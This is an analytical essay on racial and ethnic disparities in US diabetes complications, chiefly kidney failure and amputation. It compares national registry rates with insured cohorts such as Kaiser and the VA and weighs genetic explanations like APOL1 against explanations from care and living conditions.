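Bullock, Burrows and colleagues (2017), in *Vital Signs*, divided the number of adults starting treatment for diabetes-related kidney failure by the whole adult population and, separately, by the number of adults with diagnosed diabetes. Their age-adjusted rates for 2013 are below, with ratios to the White rate calculated from those rates.

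| Group | Per 100,000 adults | Ratio to White | Per 100,000 adults with diabetes | Ratio to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 42.7 | 2.8 | 329.6 | 2.1 |
| Hispanic | 34.2 | 2.2 | 223.0 | 1.4 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 26.5 | 1.7 | 152.7 | 1.0 |
| Asian | 22.2 | 1.4 | 227.4 | 1.4 |
| White | 15.5 | 1.0 | 159.0 | 1.0 |

American Indian and Alaska Native adults were 1.7 times as likely as White adults to develop kidney failure from diabetes, but among adults who already had diabetes, the two groups had about the same rate. Asian adults had a lower rate than American Indian and Alaska Native adults among all adults, but a much higher rate among those with diabetes.

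An audit of patients with diabetes needs the ratio among people with diabetes, because everyone the model scores already has the disease. Higher prevalence in one group puts more of its members in the dataset but doesn't raise each member's risk. Suppose a model predicts kidney failure among a clinic's patients with diabetes and gives Black patients 1.8 times the average risk. An auditor who expected the per-head ratio of 2.19 would conclude that the model underestimates their risk by nearly a fifth, when it matches the national estimate for people with diabetes. The per-head ratio suits other purposes, such as deciding how many dialysis places a community needs.

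The correction applies only to per-head rates. The amputation ratio of 1.69 is already per adult with diabetes, so an analyst who took the word "population" literally and divided by 1.24 would wrongly reduce it to 1.4. Per adult with diabetes, the excess for Black people is about as large for amputation (1.7) as for kidney failure (1.8).

### Kidney failure from all causes

Federal figures on kidney failure from all causes cover more groups than those on kidney failure from diabetes. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion publishes these figures as rates of new cases per million people. The racial groups in the table include people of Hispanic origin unless the label excludes them.

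| Group | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 3,355 | 3,207 | 2,258 |
| Black | 945 | 937 | 901 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 391 | 410 | 405 |
| Asian | 368 | 386 | 334 |
| White | 344 | 340 | 290 |
| Two or more races | 105 | 93 | 1,015 |
| Hispanic, any race | 577 | 573 | 541 |
| White, not Hispanic | 307 | 298 | 249 |

Pacific Islanders have by far the highest rate of any single-race group, almost eight times the White rate in 2023. The ratio was 8.4 in 2015, according to *Chapter 1* of the USRDS report by NIDDK, the federal institute that funds USRDS. Part of the excess is probably an artifact of how race is recorded. Nearly half of the people who report Pacific Islander origin in the census also report another race. If a dialysis center records such a patient only as Pacific Islander while the census counts the same person as multiracial, the patient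 is included in the case count but not in the population used to calculate the rate.

The rate for people of two or more races rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. Kidney disease develops over years, so the most likely cause is a change in how clinics or agencies recorded race. The rate for Pacific Islanders fell by about a third between 2019 and 2022, and some of that fall may be due to patients being reclassified from Pacific Islander to two or more races.

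Rates for small groups are also uncertain, and the published margins of error understate that uncertainty. The 95% interval for Pacific Islanders in 2023 runs only from 2,253 to 2,264 per million. That precision would be plausible for a group of about 330 million people, roughly the population of the whole country, and the published standard errors for the other groups fit the same population size. But fewer than a million people in the United States report only Pacific Islander origin, so chance alone could move their rate by about 100 per million in either direction. An auditor who relied on the published interval would mistake ordinary yearly variation for a real change.

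### Deaths

In 2022, the age-adjusted death rate from diabetes was 42.9 per 100,000 for Black people and 24.1 for the total population. The rate was higher for Black men (52.8) than for Black women (35.5), but the ratio to the national rate for the same sex was slightly larger for women.

Two pages from the Office of Minority Health give conflicting figures on diabetes deaths among Hispanic people. One gives a death rate of 19.6 per 100,000 in 2022, about a third lower than the national rate of 30.4. The other, a March 2026 summary, reports that Hispanic people were 17% more likely to die of diabetes in the same year. The first page labels its rates as age-adjusted, but they are almost certainly unadjusted, because its national rate does not match the 24.1 on the page about Black Americans and it cites a different table of the same federal report. As with diabetes prevalence, the unadjusted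 rate for Hispanic people looks low because the population is younger.

These rates count deaths for which diabetes was the underlying cause on the death certificate. If a person with diabetes dies of a heart attack, the underlying cause may be listed only as heart disease. Healthy People 2030 has a broader measure, deaths from any cause among adults with diagnosed diabetes. The latest figure in *Reduce the rate of death from any cause in adults with diabetes* is 15.2 deaths per 1,000 person-years, for 2010 to 2015. If all the deaths in the 2022 rate of 24.1 per 100,000 were among the tenth of adults with diagnosed diabetes, the rate in that group would be about 2.4 per 1,000. The years and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that diabetes is listed as the underlying cause for a small minority of deaths among people who have it.

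Researchers also search death certificates for combinations of conditions. *Trends in mortality related to kidney failure and diabetes mellitus* covers 1999 to 2020 and finds the highest age-adjusted death rates among Black people and among American Indian and Alaska Native people, both about 2.3 times the White rate. The Hispanic rate was 1.7 times the White rate. The study also reports that deaths fell by 64% a year among men and 67.5% a year among women between 2012 and 2015. A drop of more than 95% in three years is hard to believe, especially since *Reported Cases of End-Stage Kidney Disease* (Burrows, Koyama and Pavkov, 2022) describes the rate of new kidney failure from diabetes as level since 2010. A change in how doctors completed the certificates, or in how officials coded them, is a much better explanation. The comparison between groups may still hold if the change affected all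 of them alike.

Two other studies find a similar ranking of groups for complications that often precede amputation. In *Disparities in Peripheral Circulatory Complication‐Related Mortality in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Patients* (2025), Shahid, Ahmad and colleagues examined deaths involving poor circulation in the limbs from 1999 to 2020. The death rate per million was 19.8 for American Indian and Alaska Native people, 18.0 for Black people, 10.5 for White people and 6.1 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders combined. These four groups account for every death in the national total, so they must include Hispanic people, although the researchers describe the groups as non-Hispanic.

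Wang, Sanaka and Schechter (2026), in *National Mortality Trends in Diabetes and its Complications, 1999-2020*, studied deaths involving diabetes and bone infection. The rate was 2.1 times the White rate among American Indian and Alaska Native people, 1.8 times the White rate among Black people, and half the White rate among Asian people and Pacific Islanders combined. They found that deaths involving a hyperglycemic crisis rose by about 4% a year, while deaths involving most other complications fell. This is a conference abstract, and some of its numbers conflict. They report bone infection as a factor in 1.55% of all the deaths, but a yearly share that rose from 0.34% to 0.64%. An overall share cannot be higher than every yearly share, so the trends need confirmation.

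Both studies combine Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders into one category, which is misleading. In 2022, Asian Americans died of diabetes 29% less often than the total population, while Pacific Islanders died of it more than twice as often. The low combined rate mostly describes Asian Americans because they are a much larger group. All of these death rates are per head of population, so they partly reflect how common diabetes is in each group.

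### The fall in kidney failure among American Indians and Alaska Natives

A 2000 CDC news release reported that the number of American Indians and Alaska Natives starting treatment for kidney failure from diabetes had grown from 394 in 1990 to 719 in 1996. Bullock and colleagues reported that the age-adjusted rate in this population rose from 57.3 per 100,000 adults in 1996 to 63.5 in 1999, then fell to 26.5 by 2013. The decrease from 1996 to 2013 was 54%, the steepest of any ethnic group.

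The rate among White people rose over the same years, from 12.1 to 15.5 per 100,000, so the gap between the groups narrowed from 45.2 to 11.0. About 90% of that narrowing came from the falling rate among American Indians and Alaska Natives, which counts as progress by Braveman's standard. The rest came from the rising rate among White people.

Bullock and colleagues credit changes in care at the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that cares for members of recognized tribes. In 1986 the agency issued its first standards for diabetes care and began auditing that care at several sites. It added kidney disease to the standards in the early 1990s. Its clinics began measuring kidney function routinely, testing urine for albumin every year and prescribing ACE inhibitors and ARBs, two classes of blood pressure drugs that also slow kidney damage in patients whose urine contains albumin. In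 1997 Congress created the Special Diabetes Program for Indians, which eventually funded 301 sites.

The audits show how much practice changed:

- The share of patients with diabetes who had a prescription for an ACE inhibitor or ARB rose from 42% in 1997 to 74% in 2002. In 2014 it was 76%, compared with 56% of US adults with diabetes in 2009 to 2014.
- Average HbA1c fell from 9.0% in 1996 to 8.1% in 2014.
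- Among funded programs, the share with a diabetes clinical team rose from 30% to 96% between 1997 and 2013, and the share with a patient registry from 34% to 98%.

The evidence that better care was the main cause is fairly strong. The drugs prevented or delayed kidney failure in trials, and the steep decline began soon after prescribing increased. But the Indian Health Service had no comparison sites where it withheld the program, so nobody can calculate exactly how much of the fall the program produced. Rates also fell among Black, Hispanic and Asian adults after about 2000, which suggests that these groups shared some of the causes. The audits cover only people who use the Indian Health Service and related clinics, while the kidney failure rate covers everyone.

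Bullock and colleagues report that in 2013, half of the older patients with diabetes in the audit had a urine albumin test, compared with 40% of Medicare patients with diabetes. Another federal figure seems to contradict this account of better testing. According to the Office of Minority Health, American Indian and Alaska Native Medicare patients with diabetes were 46% less likely than others to have the test in 2022. Testing may have declined, but the 2022 figure may also miss tests that Indian Health Service clinics never billed to Medicare, so both figures could be accurate.

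*Sustained Lower Incidence of Diabetes-Related End-Stage Kidney Disease* (2020) reports that incidence among American Indian and Alaska Native adults fell from 66.7 per 100,000 in 2000 to 31.2 in 2016. Over the same period, it fell by 33% among Hispanic adults and 20% among Black adults, and rose by 10% among White adults. The 2016 rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives is higher than the 26.5 that Bullock and colleagues give for 2013, but the later study also starts from a higher rate, so the difference may come from the method rather than a real increase.

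Since 2016, progress for American Indians and Alaska Natives seems to have stopped. Their rate of kidney failure from all causes fluctuated between 364 and 413 per million from 2016 to 2023, with no clear trend. The White rate fell, so the ratio between the two rose from 1.1 to 1.4. Federal estimates of the current gap differ. The Office of Minority Health reports that American Indian and Alaska Native people were 33% more likely than the total population to be diagnosed with kidney failure in 2022, while in the Healthy People figures for that year, their rate was 4% below the national one. The two sources may use different definitions of American Indian and Alaska Native.

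CDC's *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (2026) reports that 131,564 people started treatment for kidney failure in 2023. Black people started treatment at four times the rate of White people, and Hispanic people at twice the rate. The CDC report draws on the 2025 USRDS report, which is the latest complete edition. USRDS has also released some chapters of its 2026 edition.

### What the fall says about biological explanations

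Before the decline was apparent, *NIH Researchers Find High Rates of Kidney Disease In American Indians* (1999), a news release, reported that kidney failure was 10 to 75 times as common among Native Americans with diabetes as among White people with diabetes, depending on the tribe. Peter Bennett, a senior researcher at NIH, speculated that genetic differences were one cause.

A population's genes hardly change in 17 years, so they cannot explain why its rate of kidney failure more than halved. They also cannot have fixed the gap at its 1996 size, because the gap among people with diabetes had disappeared by 2013. Genes could still make diabetes more common or make the kidneys more vulnerable to high blood pressure. Good treatment would prevent most of the harm from that vulnerability without removing it. The evidence also comes from one population, so it doesn't show how much biology contributes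 to the rates among Black people or Pacific Islanders.

Because of this fall, a model trained on 1990s records, in which American Indian patients had a much higher risk of kidney failure, would have overestimated their risk by 2013. A developer who thought the difference was biological would have had little reason to check for this error.

### People and causes missing from the counts

Doctors judge whether diabetes caused a patient's kidney failure. The 2021 USRDS *Annual Data Report* shows that 60.6% of patients who started treatment in 2019 had diabetes, but Burrows and colleagues report that diabetes was the recorded cause for 47%. Many patients with diabetes were therefore counted under another cause, often high blood pressure.

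Doctors may attribute kidney failure to diabetes more readily in some ethnic groups than in others. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* reports that, among 637,951 adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2020, diabetes was the recorded cause for 62.0% of Hispanic, 56.2% of Asian, 46.6% of White and 44.0% of Black patients. High blood pressure was the recorded cause for 40.4% of Black patients and 28.3% of White patients. Some of this difference may be real. But if doctors more readily blame blood pressure when a Black patient has both conditions, the recorded rate of diabetic kidney failure among Black people is too low. Bullock and colleagues note that a doctor who knows diabetes is common among American Indians may be quicker to name it as the cause, which could make the recorded rate for that group too high. The registry also omits people who refuse dialysis or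 die before it starts, and errors in recorded ethnicity affect every group's rate.

Undiagnosed diabetes can distort complication rates among people with diabetes. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with the disease, and 10 people in each group have an amputation. Hospitals test these patients, so all 10 in each group have a diagnosis by the time they are counted. If 200 people in the first group and 300 in the second are undiagnosed, the rates per 1,000 diagnosed people are 12.5 and 14.3. The second group appears to have a 14% higher risk, although the true risk is the same in both groups.

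A national rate also averages over very different patients. The rate of 10.0 amputation stays per 1,000 Black adults with diabetes combines people with healthy feet and people who have already lost a toe. A clinician can't use it as a particular patient's risk, and a developer shouldn't multiply every Black patient's score by 1.69 to match it.

The rates also do not explain why groups differ. In CDC's 2026 figures, 12% of Hispanic adults had chronic kidney disease short of kidney failure, about the same as the 13% of White adults, yet Hispanic people reached kidney failure at twice the rate of White people. The disease may progress faster in Hispanic patients, perhaps because they receive less treatment, or more of them may live long enough to need dialysis. The chronic kidney disease figures come from a survey that tested each person once, and the kidney failure rates come from a registry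 of people starting treatment, so neither source follows anyone from early disease to kidney failure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need records that follow the same patients for many years, such as those the health system Kaiser Permanente keeps on its members.

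## Cohorts of patients with the same insurer or health system

National rates combine people who have good insurance with people who have none, so they can't show how much of an ethnic difference in complications comes from unequal coverage. Cohort studies can give a better estimate by following people with diabetes who share an insurer or health system over several years and counting who develops each complication. If a difference between groups disappears when everyone has the same coverage, coverage probably contributed to it; if it remains, at least part of it must have another cause.

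Most of this evidence comes from two American health systems. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California is a nonprofit plan with about 3 million members, most insured through an employer. Members use Kaiser's own clinics, hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies, so one record covers nearly all their care. The Veterans Health Administration, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), treats about 9 million veterans.

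### The 2002 Kaiser study

Andrew Karter, a Kaiser epidemiologist, led a study that followed 62,432 Kaiser members with diabetes from 1995 to 1998. The members were 64% White, 14% Black, 12% Asian and 10% Hispanic. The researchers used hospital records and causes of death to identify heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and amputations not caused by injury. They also counted deaths from kidney disease as kidney failure. They adjusted for demographic, socioeconomic, behavioral and clinical factors. The table gives hazard ratios relative to White members.

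| Complication | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 2.03 | 1.85 | 1.46 |
| Heart attack | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Stroke | Not significant | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Heart failure | Not significant | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Amputation | Not significant | 0.40 | Not significant |

Black members developed kidney failure at twice the rate of White members but had heart attacks at little more than half the rate. *Ethnic Disparities in the Risk Factors, Morbidity, and Mortality of Cardiovascular Disease* (Nair, Asuzu and Dagogo-Jack, 2024), a review of heart disease and diabetes, gives 95% intervals of 1.62 to 2.54 and 0.47 to 0.66 for those two ratios, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Kidney failure was the only complication that any of the three groups developed significantly more often than White members.

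A combined outcome would hide this pattern. Suppose that each year 2 of every 1,000 White members develop kidney failure and 10 have a heart attack. Multiplying by the hazard ratios gives about 4 and 6 for Black members, for a total of about 10 per 1,000 compared with 12 for White members. A model that predicts "any major complication" could correctly rank Black members as lower risk overall, even though their risk of kidney failure is about twice that of White members.

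Shared insurance seems to have made little difference to the kidney failure ratio between Black and White patients, which was 2.03 at Kaiser and, according to Bullock and colleagues, 2.1 among all US adults with diabetes in 2013. For amputation, the national rate among Black adults with diabetes is 1.69 times the overall rate, but there was no significant gap at Kaiser. The years and adjustments differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that coverage matters more for amputation than for kidney failure.

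A later Kaiser study, *Ethnic differences in geriatric conditions and diabetes complications among older, insured adults* (Karter, Laiteerapong and colleagues, 2015), found much the same pattern in two years of records for 115,538 members aged 60 and over. After adjustment, kidney failure was 2.3 times as common among Black members as among White members, 2.6 times as common among Filipino members, 2.1 times among other Asian members and 1.9 times among Hispanic members. Amputation was about equally common among Black, Hispanic and White members, and much rarer among Asian and Filipino members. Advanced eye disease was 15 to 26% more common in every minority group than among White members. Most of the gaps were small in absolute terms. For example, about 4% of Black members and 1% of White members had kidney failure.

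The low heart attack ratio in the 2015 study may partly reflect missed deaths, because the study counted only heart attacks treated in hospital and left out people who died before they got there. Nair and colleagues describe a study of 24,443 adults, with and without diabetes, in which Black participants had fewer nonfatal coronary events than White participants but about twice the rate of fatal ones. Adjusting for risk factors, medication, education and income removed most of the excess in fatal events. The 2002 study did include deaths from heart attack, so missed deaths are a less likely explanation for its low ratio.

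Among veterans with diabetes, minority groups also had more kidney failure but less cardiovascular disease than White patients. Young, Maynard and Boyko (2003), in *Racial Differences in Diabetic Nephropathy, Cardiovascular Disease, and Mortality*, analyzed the records of 429,918 veterans with diabetes who used VA care in 1998. Compared with White veterans, the odds of kidney failure were 1.9 times as high for Black and Native American veterans, 1.8 times as high for Asian veterans and 1.4 times as high for Hispanic veterans. The odds of cardiovascular disease were 27 to 49% lower in the minority groups, and most of these groups also had a slightly lower risk of death over 18 months. However, VA staff recorded race from clinical documents or by observation, and race was unknown for 21.4% of the veterans.

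### Earlier stages of kidney disease

Kidney failure affects fewer than 1% of people with diabetes at any given time, so researchers also study albuminuria, the early leak of albumin into urine. The Diabetes Study of Northern California (DISTANCE) surveyed a sample of Kaiser members in several languages and linked their answers to their medical records. *Ethnic Differences in the Development of Albuminuria* (Choi, Karter and colleagues, 2011) followed 10,596 respondents who had no albuminuria at the start. Over about three years, 981 developed it, and a second test at least three months later confirmed each case.

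| Group | New cases per 1,000 person-years, age-standardized | Ratio to White | Hazard ratio after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Black | 27.8 | 2.0 | 1.22 |
| Filipino | 22.0 | 1.6 | 1.93 |
| Asian, not Filipino | 15.0 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| Hispanic | 13.8 | 1.0 | Not significant |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the 34 factors they measured explained little of the ethnic differences. That fits the Filipino and Asian results, where adjustment widened the gap, better than the Black result. The age-standardized rate for Black members was double the White rate, but the adjusted excess was only 22%. Their conclusion concerns social, behavioral and care factors that they added to a model already adjusted for blood pressure, HbA1c and other clinical measures. Those clinical measures may account for much of the original gap, though the rate for Black members is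 imprecise (interval 18.2 to 38.3).

In a newer Kaiser cohort, Zeng, Darbinian and colleagues (2024) found no excess risk of albuminuria, or raised urine albumin, among Black members. *Incident Albuminuria and Ethnicity Among Adults With Diabetes* covers 53,676 members aged 45 to 74, followed from 2015 to 2019. All began with normal urine albumin and a normal or nearly normal filtration rate, a blood-test estimate of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. Compared with White members, the adjusted risk of albuminuria was 10% lower for Black members, 6% lower for Hispanic members and 25% higher for Asian members and Pacific Islanders combined.

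Differences between the two studies could explain part of their disagreement. Zeng and colleagues took the lowest albumin result in each year and did not require a confirmatory test. They also adjusted for filtration rate during follow-up. Kidney disease lowers that rate, so if Black members' kidneys worsened faster, the adjustment would have hidden some of the effect. But the adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because the unadjusted shares with albuminuria in 2019 were already close, at 13.1% of Black and 13.5% of White members. Care may also have improved between the two periods.

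The broad Asian category hid a lot of variation. Zeng and colleagues found that adjusted risk was higher than for White members by 39% among Filipino members, 36% among Southeast Asian, 34% among Japanese and 19% among Chinese members, while South Asian members had no excess risk. Existing albuminuria showed a similar range in an analysis of 79,184 members, affecting 25.3% of Filipino, 16.8% of White and 14.6% of South Asian members, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Racial and ethnic differences seen in marker of early diabetic kidney disease*.

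Outside Kaiser, Asian patients appear to have less kidney disease than White patients. *Incidence of Chronic Kidney Disease among Adults with Diabetes, 2015–2020* (Tuttle, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 654,459 adults at two health systems, Providence in five western states and the University of California, Los Angeles. These patients shared a health system but not an insurer. About 354,000 had no sign of kidney disease at the start. Adjusted only for age and sex, the rate of new kidney disease was 1.56 times the White rate for Pacific Islander, 1.41 for Black, 1.33 for American Indian and Alaska Native, 1.25 for Hispanic and 0.87 for Asian patients.

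Differences in testing probably explain much of the conflict between findings on Asian patients. In the appendix to Tuttle and colleagues' paper, only 4.0% of patients had a baseline urine albumin result, while 53.3% had one for filtration rate. Kaiser gives the urine test to more than 80% of its members with diabetes every year. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that Asian Americans are more likely than White Americans to have albuminuria but less likely to have reduced filtration. A health system that rarely tests urine will therefore miss much of the kidney disease in its Asian patients.

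Tuttle and colleagues also counted a single diagnosis code as new kidney disease, and their list includes codes for kidney stones, blood in the urine and kidney injuries. The ratio of 1.25 for Hispanic patients is higher than the Hispanic-to-White ratios of 0.89, 1.04 and 1.05 calculated from the appendix's rates for separate two-year periods. In the last period, the tables imply 2.0 years of follow-up per Hispanic patient and 0.9 per White patient, which suggests that the researchers didn't classify Hispanic patients in the same way throughout. The higher rate of kidney disease among Hispanic patients in this study is therefore uncertain.

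The next table puts the kidney results together. The studies used different kinds of ratio, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Outcome | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, 2002 | New kidney failure | 2.03 | 1.46 | 1.85 |
| Young and colleagues | Existing kidney failure | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Karter and colleagues | Existing kidney failure | 2.31 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
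| Choi and colleagues | New albuminuria | 1.22 | Not significant | 1.35 |
| Zeng and colleagues | New albuminuria | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.25, with Pacific Islanders |
| Tuttle and colleagues | New chronic kidney disease | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.87 |

For Black patients, the gap is widest at kidney failure and much smaller, or absent, at albuminuria, the first sign of kidney damage. This suggests that much of the difference arises as kidney disease progresses. The figures for albuminuria and kidney failure come from different years and patients, so nobody has shown this directly in one cohort.

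### Nerve and eye damage in a clinical trial

Routine records miss complications that nobody has tested for. Clinical trials avoid some of this because staff examine every participant on a schedule. In *Risk Trajectories of Type 2 Diabetes–Related Microvascular Complications Across Racial/Ethnic Groups*, Parab, Gao and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from 2003 to 2009 on 6,326 people in ACCORD, a trial of intensive diabetes treatment at 77 sites in the United States and Canada.

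Kidney outcomes did not differ significantly by ethnicity, either at the start or in the trend over time. Among White participants, 68% had at least one sign of nerve damage at the start, compared with 56% of Black participants. Eye problems were more common among Black participants, affecting 48% of them and 38% of White participants.

The kidney result doesn't contradict the Kaiser studies, because Parab and colleagues counted a 20-point fall in filtration rate as a kidney outcome, which is far more common than kidney failure. Their third group, "other", had 1,156 members, including 405 Hispanic participants as well as Asian, American Indian and French Canadian participants, so its results don't describe any single ethnic group.

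### Amputation after a foot ulcer

The VA evidence on amputation conflicts with Kaiser's. *Facility-Level Variation in Major Leg Amputation* (Suzuki, Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues, 2025) followed 86,094 veterans for a year after a first diagnosis of a diabetic foot ulcer between 2016 and 2021. Of these veterans, 3.8% had a leg amputated above or below the knee. By the study's counts, the rate was 7.4% among Black veterans and 3.0% among White veterans.

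The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses, neighborhood disadvantage, distance from a major hospital and whether the ulcer already involved gangrene or bone infection. After adjustment, the odds of amputation were still 1.92 times as high for Black veterans as for White veterans, and 1.76 times as high for American Indian and Alaska Native veterans. Hispanic veterans had 1.42 times the odds of non-Hispanic veterans. The estimate for American Indian and Alaska Native veterans is based on only 42 amputations, and an earlier conference abstract by the same group, *Racial/ethnic disparities and facility-level variation in major lower limb amputation* (2025), reported it as 2.08.

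The Kaiser studies began with everyone who had diabetes, whereas the VA study began with people who already had an ulcer. Both results could be right if Black patients get fewer ulcers but lose a leg more often once they have one. For example, if 700 of 10,000 White patients have an ulcer and 3% of those lose a leg, the total is 21 amputations. If 300 of 10,000 Black patients have an ulcer and 7% of those lose a leg, the total is also 21. Nerve damage leads to many ulcers, and it was less common among Black participants in ACCORD. But ulcers would have to be less than half as common among Black patients for the amputation totals to match, and the gap in nerve damage is much smaller than that.

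The type of amputation probably matters more. The VA study counted only the loss of a leg, while the 2002 Kaiser study counted lower-limb amputations, which usually include toes. Suzuki and colleagues describe minor amputation as a way to save the rest of the limb. If White patients more often lose a toe and Black patients more often lose a leg, a count of all amputations could show no difference between the two groups.

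The odds of amputation also varied widely between hospitals. Suzuki and colleagues compared a veteran's odds at two randomly chosen VA facilities and estimated a median ratio of 1.85, about the same size as the difference between Black and White veterans. For death within a year, the median ratio was only 1.16. If some facilities had sicker patients than the records showed, their death rates should have varied more too. The researchers therefore think the variation in amputation comes mainly from differences in foot care, including early referral and surgery to restore blood flow.

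The model compares patients largely within the same facility, so differences between facilities don't explain most of the excess amputations among Black veterans. Bringing every VA facility up to the standard of the best might prevent many amputations and still leave an ethnic gap.

### The case for a genetic explanation

The 2002 Kaiser researchers wrote that the differences remaining after adjustment suggested a possible genetic origin, unmeasured environmental factors, or both. Press coverage gave more weight to genes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ethnicity Influences Diabetes Damage, Study Finds* (2002), Karter said there was probably a genetic link. KFF Health News' *Diabetes Complications Related to Genetic Factors More Than Access to Care* reported that the study had found that genetic background mattered more than medical care.

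The study could not support that headline. The researchers inferred a possible role for genes from what their adjustments left unexplained, which includes the effects of everything they did not measure or measured badly. The hazard ratio for amputation was 0.40, so the rate among Asian members was 60% lower than among White members, and the White rate was 2.5 times the Asian rate. The KFF Health News summary instead reported that other groups were 60% more likely than Asian members to have an amputation.

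Since then, geneticists have found one gene, *APOL1*, with a large effect on kidney disease. Some people with recent African ancestry carry variants of it that protect against the parasite that causes sleeping sickness but can damage the kidney's filters. The risk is mostly in people who inherit two copies. In *Apolipoprotein L1 genetic testing, family history of hypertension, and kidney disease*, a 2026 study of Black participants at one Midwestern medical center, 17% had such a high-risk genotype.

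*APOL1* variants are less strongly linked to diabetic kidney disease than to other kidney diseases. *Molecular Mechanisms of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease* (2026) lists the strongest associations as scarring diseases of the kidney's filters, HIV-related kidney disease, and progressive chronic kidney disease. *Apolipoproteins in Chronic Kidney Disease and Kidney Transplant* (2025) reports no consistent link between the variants and how common or severe diabetic kidney disease is. *Genomics in Diabetic Kidney Disease* (2024) suggests that the variants may make existing disease progress faster without causing more cases. Ojo (2024) goes further in *Surrogate Clinical End Points in Studies of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease*, calling the high-risk genotype an established factor in progression, including in people with diabetes, and describing *APOL1* disease as the major driver of racial disparities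 in chronic kidney disease.

Faster progression would fit the cohort results, in which the difference between Black and White patients is larger for kidney failure than for albuminuria. *APOL1* could also contribute to the difference in kidney failure without affecting diabetic kidney disease, because the 2002 study counted any kidney failure in people with diabetes and so would have included cases caused mainly by *APOL1*.

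To estimate roughly how large the effect would have to be, suppose that 17% of Black members have a high-risk genotype that multiplies their risk of kidney failure by some factor, and that the rest have the same risk as White members.

Ratio of Black to White risk = 1 + 0.17 × (factor − 1)

If the genotype doubles the risk, the ratio is only 1.17. To produce the observed 2.03, it would have to multiply the risk by about 7. The genotype has effects at least that large in some other kidney diseases, but the inconsistent findings in diabetes make a sevenfold effect there hard to believe. *APOL1* therefore probably accounts for some of the difference between Black and White patients, but not all of it. It can't explain the high rates among Filipino and other Asian members, because the variants are found in people with recent African ancestry.

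Other evidence for inheritance comes from families. *Nonpodocyte Roles of APOL1 Variants* (2023) notes that kidney failure clusters in African American families more than high blood pressure, diabetes and socioeconomic status can explain. But relatives also share diets, neighborhoods and often doctors, so this clustering is weaker evidence than a tested gene. A large ethnic difference can also shrink without genetic change, as it did for kidney failure among American Indians and Alaska Natives.

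### The case for living conditions and care

Kaiser members have the same insurer but live in different circumstances. In the 2015 study by Karter and colleagues, 37% of Black and 28% of Hispanic members lived in economically deprived neighborhoods, compared with 10% of White members. The researchers adjusted for neighborhood deprivation, but a neighborhood score doesn't measure a person's own savings, working hours or diet, or where they lived 20 years earlier.

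Earlier exposure is a particular problem because kidney damage takes years to develop. Someone who joins Kaiser at 55 may have had ten years of untreated high blood sugar while uninsured. The record shows this member's current HbA1c and date of diagnosis, but adjusting for both would still not account for those ten years. In the same study, 30% of Black members had been diagnosed with diabetes at least 15 years earlier, compared with about 20% in most other groups. Choi and colleagues also name long-term exposure to high blood sugar and blood pressure as a possible cause of the differences they couldn't explain.

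Members with the same insurance don't necessarily get the same care. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Black members were more likely than White members to have diagnosed high blood pressure (82.4% vs. 77.5%) but less likely to be taking an ACE inhibitor or ARB (63.6% vs. 68.9%), blood pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys. Blood pressure guidelines of the time recommended other drugs first for many Black patients, which may explain some of this gap. In the DISTANCE survey, Filipino and Hispanic members more often reported poor communication with their doctors. Even with equal coverage, patients who can't follow their doctor's advice benefit less from it.

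Evidence about access to specialists is strongest for amputation. Humphries (2025), in *Social and Structural Determinants of Lower Extremity Amputations in Diabetes*, reviews a study in which high-risk Black and Hispanic patients with foot ulcers saw specialists less often and later than White patients did. Earlier referral lowered amputation rates. Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely to have surgery to restore blood flow to the leg. Humphries reports that amputation rates rise by 4.4% for every $10,000 drop in median household income.

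A comparison between the United States and Britain supports a social explanation for racial disparities in amputation. Luk, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Heterogeneity in the development of diabetes-related complications* that African Americans have more amputations than White Americans, while British studies have not consistently found an excess among people of African descent. If inherited biology were the main cause, a similar excess should appear in both countries. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two populations differ in ancestry and migration history.

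Luk and colleagues report that insured minority patients have 1.5 to 2 times the kidney failure risk of White patients, even when their care is comparable. They still judge that social and clinical factors explain more of the variation in complications between populations than biology does. This seems right for amputation, but the evidence for kidney failure is more mixed. Among Black patients, *APOL1*, years of poorly controlled blood pressure and unequal treatment probably all contribute. Filipino patients have some of the highest kidney risks in the Kaiser data, but researchers have no comparably well-supported explanation for this.

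### People and treatments outside the cohorts

These studies can't measure what happens to people without insurance, and they lose people whose coverage changes. Karter and colleagues required two years of nearly continuous membership, which leaves out many people who lost their insurance along with a job. Excluding people who leave could make a group look healthier than it is if its sickest members are the most likely to do so. VA patients have stable access but are mostly men, who made up 98.3% of the foot ulcer cohort.

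Researchers often leave small ethnic groups out of the analysis. Karter and colleagues excluded 532 Native American, Pacific Islander and other members because there were too few of them, and another 4,902 whose ethnicity was missing. Tuttle and colleagues reported results for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and for Pacific Islanders, but each group made up less than 1% of their cohort. Black patients made up 4.6% of the cohort, compared with 15.6% of US adults with diabetes.

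Kaiser also tests its patients unusually thoroughly. By contrast, *Concordance with Screening and Treatment Guidelines for Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) found that fewer than a quarter of patients with type 2 diabetes in its cohort received the recommended kidney screening. In a system that tests so few patients, the recorded ethnic gap in early kidney disease may mostly reflect differences in who gets tested.

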